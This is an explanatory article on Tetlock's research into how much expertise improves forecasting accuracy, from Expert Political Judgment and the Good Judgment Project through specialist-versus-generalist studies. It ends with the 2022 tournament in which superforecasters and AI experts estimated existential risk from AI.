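# Tetlock's finding that extra expertise adds little forecasting accuracy, and its use in judging AI forecasts

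## What Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasts found

Forecasts about artificial intelligence come from people who know the subject, such as the researchers who build AI systems, and from people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. When the two groups disagree about how soon AI will do something, or how dangerous it will be, people who side with the second group often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He spent almost twenty years collecting and scoring the forecasts of political experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock found that a moderate amount of knowledge makes a forecaster a good deal more accurate, but further specialisation adds very little, a pattern known as diminishing returns to expertise. The finding is narrower than its reputation suggests, mostly because of how Tetlock ran the study.

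### The experts and the questions

Tetlock, then teaching at Berkeley, picked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to *Everybody's an Expert* (2005), Louis Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book. They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they took part anonymously. The typical participant had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience, Jason Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, his summary of the book. The forecasting ran from the mid-1980s to 2003.

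Tetlock asked participants questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether Canada would break up. He gave most of these questions three possible outcomes: things stay as they are, there is more of something (such as political freedom or economic growth), or there is less of it. For economic growth, the outcomes might be a rate below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Most of the forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead.

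The study's main comparison is between experts' forecasts inside their own fields and forecasts outside them. A scholar of South Africa, for example, is a specialist on apartheid and, in Tetlock's word, a "dilettante" on Quebec. Specialists and dilettantes are similar people, and often the same people, so their general education and intelligence are roughly equal. Any difference in their accuracy should therefore come mostly from knowledge of the subject.

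Accounts of the study differ on how many forecasts it collected. Menand reports 82,361, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives some 28,000, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately. An expert who answers a three-outcome question states three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The division leaves a remainder, which fits Menand's remark that most but not all of the questions had three outcomes. The smaller number is the better guide to the amount of evidence, since the third probability follows from the other two. It works out at roughly a hundred questions per expert.

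### How to score a probability

Tetlock judged the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated expert calls 10% likely should happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If governments lose 30% of elections, a forecaster who always gives the government a 30% chance of losing has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the forecasts are the same for governments that lose and governments that win.

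The Brier score reflects both. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better. If an expert gives the three outcomes 70%, 20% and 10% and the first one happens, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the second happens, it is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. Someone who gives a third to each outcome scores about 0.67 whatever happens.

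The confident forecast is therefore risky. If the outcomes occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, as forecast, the expert averages 0.46 and easily beats the guesser. If the true frequencies are 40%, 35% and 25%, the expert still has the order right but averages 0.79 and loses, because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of knowing the order.

For yes-or-no questions the score reduces to a single squared gap between 0 and 1, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, split it into parts:

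Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and how often the events given those probabilities happened. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the base rate (how often events of that kind happen) multiplied by one minus the base rate. Resolution measures discrimination. It increases as the events a forecaster calls likely, and those they call unlikely, happen at rates further from the base rate.

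### Who did better than whom

Formal statistical models performed best by a wide margin, followed by simple rules that extrapolate the recent past. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert did slightly worse than these rules and slightly better than equal-odds guessing, which Tetlock called the chimp. However, Steve LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that the average forecaster beat or tied some simple rules. Berkeley undergraduates performed worst.

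Menand was harsher in his review, writing that the experts did worse than if they had assigned equal odds to every outcome, and that dart-throwing monkeys would have beaten them. That claim applies only to calibration. Equal odds are hard to beat on calibration because a person who always answers "one third" will be about right on average, as long as the three outcomes occur about equally often. The same person scores zero on discrimination, so any expert with some ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones does better. On both measures together, the experts come out ahead of equal odds, though not by much for people who do this for a living.

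People now apply Tetlock's finding about specialists to AI. In Menand's summary, specialists in a region were not significantly more reliable about it than non-specialists. Tetlock wrote in his book that there was no reason to think contributors to top journals were any better at reading an emerging situation than "journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*". Gardner and Tetlock later wrote that the benefit of more expertise levels off at about the knowledge of an attentive reader of a publication like *The Economist*. They described the predictive value that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add beyond that point as "disconcertingly close to zero".

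The comparison with newspaper readers rests on the scores of the dilettantes, who were professional analysts of politics and economics forecasting a country or topic they did not study. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Bryan Caplan (2007) counts only one major comparison between experts and laypeople in Tetlock's book. The laypeople were Berkeley psychology majors, a pretty select group by ordinary standards, and they did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

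The curve of accuracy against expertise has, in effect, three points. Accuracy rises steeply from the undergraduates to the dilettantes, then stays almost level from the dilettantes to the specialists. These data cannot show exactly where the curve bends between a psychology student and a political scientist reading outside the field. The finding supports treating a well-informed professional from a neighbouring field as roughly the specialist's equal on questions like Tetlock's, but it does not support treating someone who has not followed the subject that way.

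### Why more knowledge stopped helping

Part of the explanation is that political events are hard to predict. Gardner and Tetlock compare politics with the weather, where forecasts are good for a few days but of little use beyond a week, and better science extends that range only somewhat. Politics is also difficult to forecast because people keep reacting to one another's guesses. Before the Arab uprisings of 2011, analysts had known for years that conditions in Tunisia and Egypt could lead to unrest. Then a single Tunisian fruit seller's protest set off the revolts. Specialists knew more about the background conditions, but they could not use that knowledge to predict when the revolts would start. If an attentive reader already knows most of what is predictable about such events, a specialist can add little.

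Specialists also lost some of their advantage. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can do quite well by sticking to it, and in politics the base rate usually favours the status quo. Tetlock's forecasters gave too much probability to change, and LeCompte reports that the error was larger among specialists than among dilettantes. Specialists also overpredicted rare events by more than dilettantes did.

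One of Tetlock's exercises suggests how this happens. Experts first gave probabilities that Canada would or would not break up, and these summed to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum outcomes and economic conditions, and the experts' probabilities for these summed to 1.58 on average. Picturing a path to an event makes the event seem more likely. The effect was stronger in specialists than in dilettantes, presumably because a person who knows a country well can think of more ways it could break up.

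On Collins's reading of the book, expertise in a subject increases confidence more than accuracy, and the Brier arithmetic above shows how overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. Political experts seldom get the feedback that would correct their overconfidence. A commentator on Russia may wait years to learn how a forecast turned out, and then dispute whether it was right. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and learn within days whether they were right, and Gardner and Tetlock rank them, along with professional bridge players, among the best-calibrated groups studied.

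These explanations have different implications outside politics. If the events are unpredictable, changing how experts forecast will not help much. If experts neglect base rates and lack feedback, specialists who learn to use base rates and get feedback might forecast more accurately than people with less expertise.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and the average of many forecasts

The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience, ideology, or access to classified information. Tetlock writes in his opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that "what experts think matters far less than how they think." He took the labels for the two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs know one big thing and extend it to every case, while foxes know many small things, combine them, and doubt grand theories. Foxes had better calibration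 and discrimination. They beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules, whereas hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. After a forecast failed, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) prescribed, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. After a success, the figures were 60% for foxes and 80% for hedgehogs. Hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range questions in their own specialities, where deep knowledge may have given them more material to defend their theories. Expertise could therefore have made hedgehogs less accurate, even though it made little difference to specialists' accuracy on average.

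Hedgehogs' forecasts were much more accurate when averaged than individually. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs made large errors in different directions, with one expecting a boom where another expected a collapse, so averaging cancelled much of the error.

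A survey of experts can produce a decent combined forecast even when the typical respondent forecasts poorly, because averaging cancels errors that differ. Tetlock's hedgehogs came from rival ideological camps, so their errors could cancel. In a field whose members share a theory, or a reason to hope for or fear some outcome, the average will keep the error they have in common.

### Were the questions too hard?

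Caplan, an economist who usually sides with experts against the public, thought Tetlock's book might be the best ever written on political psychology. He still argued that its questions were too hard for experts and too easy for "chimps", meaning random guessers. *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) bases the first criticism on a rule in the book's methodological appendix, which says that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan takes "dumb" to mean dumb to a typical expert in the field. On that reading, Tetlock excluded questions on which experts have reached a solid consensus and kept the ones they dispute. The second criticism is about the answer ranges. With growth divided at 1.75% and 3.25%, random guesses can hardly go badly wrong, because the ranges leave no way to predict an absurd figure such as a million per cent.

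The point about ranges is fair, but it applies to the comparison between experts and random guessing. Specialists and dilettantes chose among the same ranges, so it doesn't undermine the finding that extra expertise added little accuracy. Question selection is a more serious problem, because the filter would have removed many questions whose answers everyone in a field knows and outsiders may not. Specialists should gain on dilettantes on those questions. Tetlock measured the value of specialising on contested political questions a few years out, and it could be much larger on settled ones.

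Tetlock's data later showed that specialists were more accurate than other forecasters on one topic, the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he added questions about which borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. On nuclear weapons, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found an average Brier score of 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for the other forecasters. Calibration was almost the same in the two groups, and the specialists' lead came from resolution, 0.046 against 0.023. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance.

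The samples were tiny. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status in the whole period. Tetlock and colleagues present the result only as a reason for further work. Still, the most natural reading is that expertise improves forecasts more in some subjects than in others. A state's progress from centrifuges to a bomb follows fairly stable patterns of cause and effect, which people can study. There may be no comparable body of knowledge about secession.

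The journal *Critical Review* held a symposium on the book in 2010. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, was surprised only that anyone had expected a different result. He sees expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts about a subject, and he says experts' training does not include a reliable method for turning facts into predictions. His article, *Judging Judgment*, argues that certain formal models do have such a method and have outperformed both experts and rival models.

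Tetlock and Gardner answered this argument a year later in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), a reply to critics. Bueno de Mesquita's method takes its raw information from area experts. Even if it outperforms 80% of them individually, the simple average of their forecasts often does too, so the model has to beat that average on questions and scoring rules that a neutral referee sets in advance.

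The same reply addressed a defence of hedgehogs by the economist John Cochrane, who suggested that they are strongest at conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock doubted this but granted that it is very hard to test, since a forecaster who turns out wrong can nearly always say that the condition was never quite met. They were more receptive to the idea that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular hits, the correct forecasts of events that nobody else saw coming. Hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and whether the hits justify them depends on how bad it would be to miss a real event. In the book, Tetlock had tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount of credit raised the hedgehogs' scores to match the foxes'.

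Caplan also complained that the book did too little to stop demagogues from misusing it. Tetlock has since tried to prevent such misuse. He and Gardner criticised cynics who cite the results in support of "populist know-nothingism", and in 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts performed. They added that the study had not shown that experts were no better than chimps.

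A different doubt concerns the book's use in arguments about AI. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, thinks the 2005 evidence is not suited to comparing experts with skilled forecasters, because no skilled amateurs had yet been identified. Tetlock chose both the specialists and the dilettantes by profession, without any record of their accuracy. He began looking for people with such a record only in 2011, when his Good Judgment team entered a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency.

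## Volunteer forecasters, intelligence analysts and specialists in other fields

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events around the world, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Tetlock led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that favored their own theories.

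The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people started the first year. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They were not selected for knowledge of particular subjects, such as Italian politics. Over the first two years they made forecasts on 199 questions, which stayed open for about 100 days on average, and they could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

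The researchers also ran experiments inside the tournament. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental groups, roughly the top 2% of participants, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five teams of their own.

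The second-year Brier scores below (lower is better) cover questions that stayed open at least a month and are grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
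| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when much more was known. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) calls them "partly discovered and partly created". Some of their lead may come from working alongside other very good forecasters. The researchers moved all 60 superforecasters into elite teams and kept no comparable group outside them, so the scores don't show how much of the lead came from the teams rather than the forecasters' own ability.

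There is good evidence that skilled forecasters can be "discovered" from their track records. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues excluded the superforecasters and ranked the other participants on the first 25 questions to close. The top 100 stayed ahead of the bottom 100 for the rest of the two years, by about half a standard deviation on average. If accuracy were mostly luck, that gap should have disappeared. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters.

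The benefits of training and teamwork are more disputed. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, and questions usually get easier as their closing dates approach. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the data with a model meant to separate forecasting ability from those choices. In the best-fitting models, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other participants partly in which questions they answered and when. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions over the same period.

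Mellers's reply is reasonable for a tournament, but it is less useful to someone who wants a probability today on a question the forecaster did not choose. Still, timing can't fully explain the superforecasters' lead, because they were ahead at every stage of a question.

### What the accurate forecasters had in common

Mellers and colleagues examined what correlated with accuracy among 743 people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. These people had made more than 150,000 forecasts in total. A lower Brier score is better, so a negative correlation between a trait and the score means that people with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

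Frequent updating had the strongest correlation with the score, at −0.49. Working in a team and spending longer on a question each had a correlation of −0.30, a test of abstract reasoning −0.23, and training −0.17. Two tests of political knowledge, one each year, had correlations of −0.18 and −0.20. Open-mindedness had a weaker correlation, at −0.10. The fox-hedgehog distinction, which was important in Tetlock's book, had no significant correlation with accuracy, although the researchers measured it with a single question asking people which animal they resembled.

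Squaring a trait's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with that trait, which is about 24% for updating and only about 4% for political knowledge. But these volunteers were unusually able. They averaged 2.10 on a three-question reasoning test, against 2.18 for students at MIT. Because the comparison is only among well-informed people, it probably understates how much knowledge would matter across the whole population.

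The figure for updating also needs careful interpretation, because the project averaged each person's score over the days a question was open. This gave people who revised their forecasts as news came in an advantage over people who forecast only once. When the researchers used only first forecasts, the updating effect disappeared, as expected, but the associations with knowledge, intelligence, training and teamwork stayed strong.

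So knowledge still helps, even among educated people who follow the news. This is consistent with the 2005 result, because the knowledge tests measured how well someone follows world affairs in general. Their true-or-false items, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute, can't distinguish a specialist on the Caucasus from a keen newspaper reader. The project therefore provides much more evidence about the part of Tetlock's curve where accuracy is still rising than about the flat part.

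The project does add a way to find good forecasters without relying on credentials, which is to ask people a few dozen questions and keep score. Its volunteers also saw updated scores whenever a question closed, feedback that Tetlock's political experts had lacked. The link between abstract reasoning and accuracy weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if practice made up for some differences in ability. The project did not test whether specialists would have gained as much from the same practice.

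### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst, although the analysts had access to intercepted communications and other classified material. People have repeated the figure since, often as proof that talented amateurs beat experts.

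The study usually cited for it is by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with those from the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining its volunteers' forecasts. In the market, analysts traded on the outcomes of events, and the price served as the probability. The comparison covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's Brier score was 0.15 and the analysts' was 0.23, which made the project's score 34.7% lower before rounding.

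The winning method, called "All Surveys Logit", took the latest forecasts from a selection of volunteers and gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising test results. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The usual reason for this adjustment is that each forecaster lacks information the others have and so stays cautious, which makes a plain average too cautious. Goldstein and colleagues picked this method after seeing the results, which would normally overstate its accuracy, but they noted that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

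Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin disputed the popular version of the claim in their 2022 review for Arb. They point out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers came from the same pool in each case, so the algorithm the project used to combine their forecasts probably accounts for a good part of the 34.7%. Yagudin guesses that the same algorithm would have greatly improved the analysts' forecasts, but nobody has tried it. Other possible explanations include the volunteers' pay and a tendency among analysts to trust information more because it is secret.

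Leech and Yagudin at first wrote that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community. A reader objected that the comparison was with the project's pool, which contained many ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin corrected their review after Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed this. A 2017 article by members of the project had made the same mistake.

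Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, conceded most of this in a published reply. They acknowledged that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion, and that they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They noted that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column can't have been based on the finished study.

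The remaining argument combines comparisons from two different years. In 2014–15 the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of All Surveys Logit. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, a superforecaster market might also have beaten it. This inference is plausible, but the two comparisons used different sets of questions.

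Even a clear win over the analysts' market would be weak evidence about specialists. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for the US government, noted in a comment on the review that analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered a wide range of subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, so some may have kept to their fields and others may have deliberately forecast outside them. Nobody knows how many of the analysts' forecasts came from specialists and how many from dilettantes, in Tetlock's terms.

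It is also unclear whether the market is more accurate than the reports that analysts normally write. One study found that it was, but Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, was not persuaded. In that study, five outside analysts read the reports and guessed the probabilities they implied. The guesses were accurate only when the reader was a good forecaster, so the scores may have reflected the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

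Part of the 30% claim still holds. A large group of outsiders with no access to secrets, combined with a good algorithm, produced better forecasts than a market of professionals who had that access. This matters a lot to an agency deciding how to collect forecasts, but it isn't a comparison between superforecasters and people who know the subject.

### Specialists against generalists in other fields

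Direct comparisons of that kind are rare. The best one Leech and Yagudin found was a study of disease forecasting by Sell and colleagues, in which health professionals and trained forecasters performed about equally well. An unpublished extension was the only study in the review to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

A larger body of evidence comes from asking academics to predict the results of experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people to do a simple online task under 18 schemes of pay and encouragement. They showed 208 economists and psychologists the results of three schemes and asked them to predict the other 15. Academics with more citations, higher rank or published work on the topic did not predict more accurately. Full professors were, if anything, slightly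 less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students in economics were at least as accurate as either.

Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, business students clearly less accurate, and online workers much less accurate. This pattern closely resembles the curve in Tetlock's book, where accuracy rises steeply with expertise at first and then levels off. But when DellaVigna and Pope checked only whether people had put the schemes in the right order, the non-experts did as well as the experts, so the experts had no advantage for someone who only needs to know which scheme works best. The online workers had misjudged the general level of effort, which doesn't affect the ranking.

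As in the Good Judgment Project, past accuracy predicted performance better than credentials did. DellaVigna and Pope used measures such as effort, confidence and accuracy on a trial question to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. This group beat the academic experts by 15%.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found much the same as that one experiment, but across 100 research projects with 53,298 forecasts. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field added nothing. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

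*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found that social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction more accurately if they had expertise in the topic. Even so, the teams of social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Teams that used simpler models and relied on past data also did better than other teams, so some of the specialists' advantage may have come from their methods.

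In Tetlock's long-range data, specialists' most striking advantage over generalists was on nuclear weapons. A follow-up study, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measured how well each group separated the countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The specialists' lead grew with distance, though one might expect expertise to fail at long range.

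Specialists did better because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, while generalists gave it 51%, and the gaps were similar for India and North Korea. Specialists were also less worried about most of the countries that had a motive to build a bomb but never did, such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. They were wrong about Iran, which they gave a 52% chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the specialists' advantage would have vanished if Iran had gone nuclear and led a chain of other countries to do the same.

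The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the same data, suggested that the record is mixed because expertise should help most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Nuclear programmes fit that description, but border changes don't, because they have too many different causes. In the pay experiments, the causes may have been too obvious for expertise to help much, since most people already have a fair idea of what makes others work harder. The explanation is sensible, but Treisman proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new questions.

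These findings provide little basis for any general rule. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found surprisingly few studies comparing them with experts and were dissatisfied with the quality of those studies. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research they cited did not include superforecasters, and said the best results come from using forecasters and experts together. His objection to the review is fair, but it also means that the studies can't show that superforecasters beat experts.

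Leech and Yagudin suggested, with 33% confidence, that expertise, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly would be enough to become one of the best forecasters. They also thought that knowledge of the field might improve forecasts about machine learning. To predict what a larger AI model will be able to do, a forecaster has to understand how performance changes with size, which takes some technical background. With 40% confidence, they suggested looking for competent machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, then choosing among them by track record.

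## Superforecasters and experts on AI risk: the 2022 tournament and its first results

From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, put the same questions to superforecasters and AI experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other causes would kill much or all of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered dozens of shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI test scores and the cost of clean hydrogen.

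The 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change in universities, companies and think tanks, and AI experts outnumbered climate experts. Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described the recruitment in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them counted as experts. Karger calls the group a convenience sample because it contains only people willing to spend four months on the project.

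Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout, and cash prizes went to those whose comments were voted most useful by their teammates.

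Rewarding accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments work badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A small prize in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to work harder today. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the long-range questions, it rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. Participants also stated their own beliefs, without a reward, and the risk estimates people usually cite come from those answers.

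### What the two groups predicted

The estimates below are group medians for the period up to 2100. The expert figures come from specialists in each risk, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
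| Asteroids or other natural causes lead to extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Karger had thought that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities and so exaggerate every danger. The two groups' near-identical figures for natural causes count against that. The groups agreed when they had a base rate to work from, as with asteroid impacts, which have a long record, but disagreed about dangers that have no such record.

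The two groups also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written arguments, the less worried participants expected technical progress to slow, regulation to work, or people to refrain from using dangerous systems.

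Months of debate did little to resolve the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Persuasion may explain little of the experts' shift. Karger noted that the news during those months could have reassured them, and that many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

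In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, giving them eight weeks to read, forecast and argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all of them experts, ended with a median forecast of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended at 0.12%.

### Which group to trust

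Both sides can cite Tetlock's research. The case for trusting the superforecasters starts with his finding that specialists forecast barely more accurately than well-informed outsiders. If knowing more about AI adds little accuracy, then a record of accurate forecasts, which the superforecasters have, is a better reason to trust a forecaster. The specialists Tetlock studied also overestimated the probability of change and of rare events, and human extinction would be an extreme case of both.

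People on this side also suspect that those who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field. A passage from the full report, quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), gives some support for this. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the experts joined the field because they were already worried, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But people may also become worried by studying the subject, and the meetup figures aren't enough to tell which happened.

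Selection affected the superforecasters as well. Three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them. If so, the participating experts were less worried than their field as a whole, the participating superforecasters were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the real gap between the groups is wider than the table shows. Karger doubts that the expert sample was very unrepresentative, because its estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys.

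The case for the experts is that the superforecasters earned their title on a different kind of question, such as forecasting elections, protests and the price of gold over a year or two. AI has improved along fairly regular trends called scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the data and computing power used to train it. Specialists knew those trends well in 2022. On this view, AI is more like the spread of nuclear weapons, where Tetlock's specialists had an advantage, than like secession, where they had none.

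Tetlock's finding also applies only to outsiders who already know a good deal, as his dilettantes did. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when even a careful newspaper reader knew much less about language models than about Russia. Some of the superforecasters may therefore have known little enough about AI that learning more would have made their forecasts more accurate.

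That argument is strong for questions about what AI systems will be able to do, but weaker for extinction, which also depends on how governments, companies and armies respond and how hard it would be to kill everyone. AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting those things, and neither they nor the superforecasters have a record of forecasting anything like extinction.

### How much the choice matters

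A weighted geometric mean of odds combines the two estimates, which avoids having to choose between them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the experts' 3% becomes 0.0309 and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.0038. Raising each number to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and converting back to a probability gives the combined estimate. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is then about 0.8% if the experts get one third of the weight, and about 1.5% if they get two thirds.

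A safety measure justified only if the risk exceeds 1% would fail with the first set of weights and pass with the second. The choice of averaging method also affects the result. An ordinary weighted average of the same two probabilities gives higher figures, about 1.3% and 2.1%, because it is less sensitive to how small the lower probability is.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) used both groups' estimates to weigh the benefits of science against the dangers of new technology, and the results depended heavily on which group's he used. Karger advises doing the calculation with each group's estimates. If the answer is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, and if it changes, one should be less confident in the answer.

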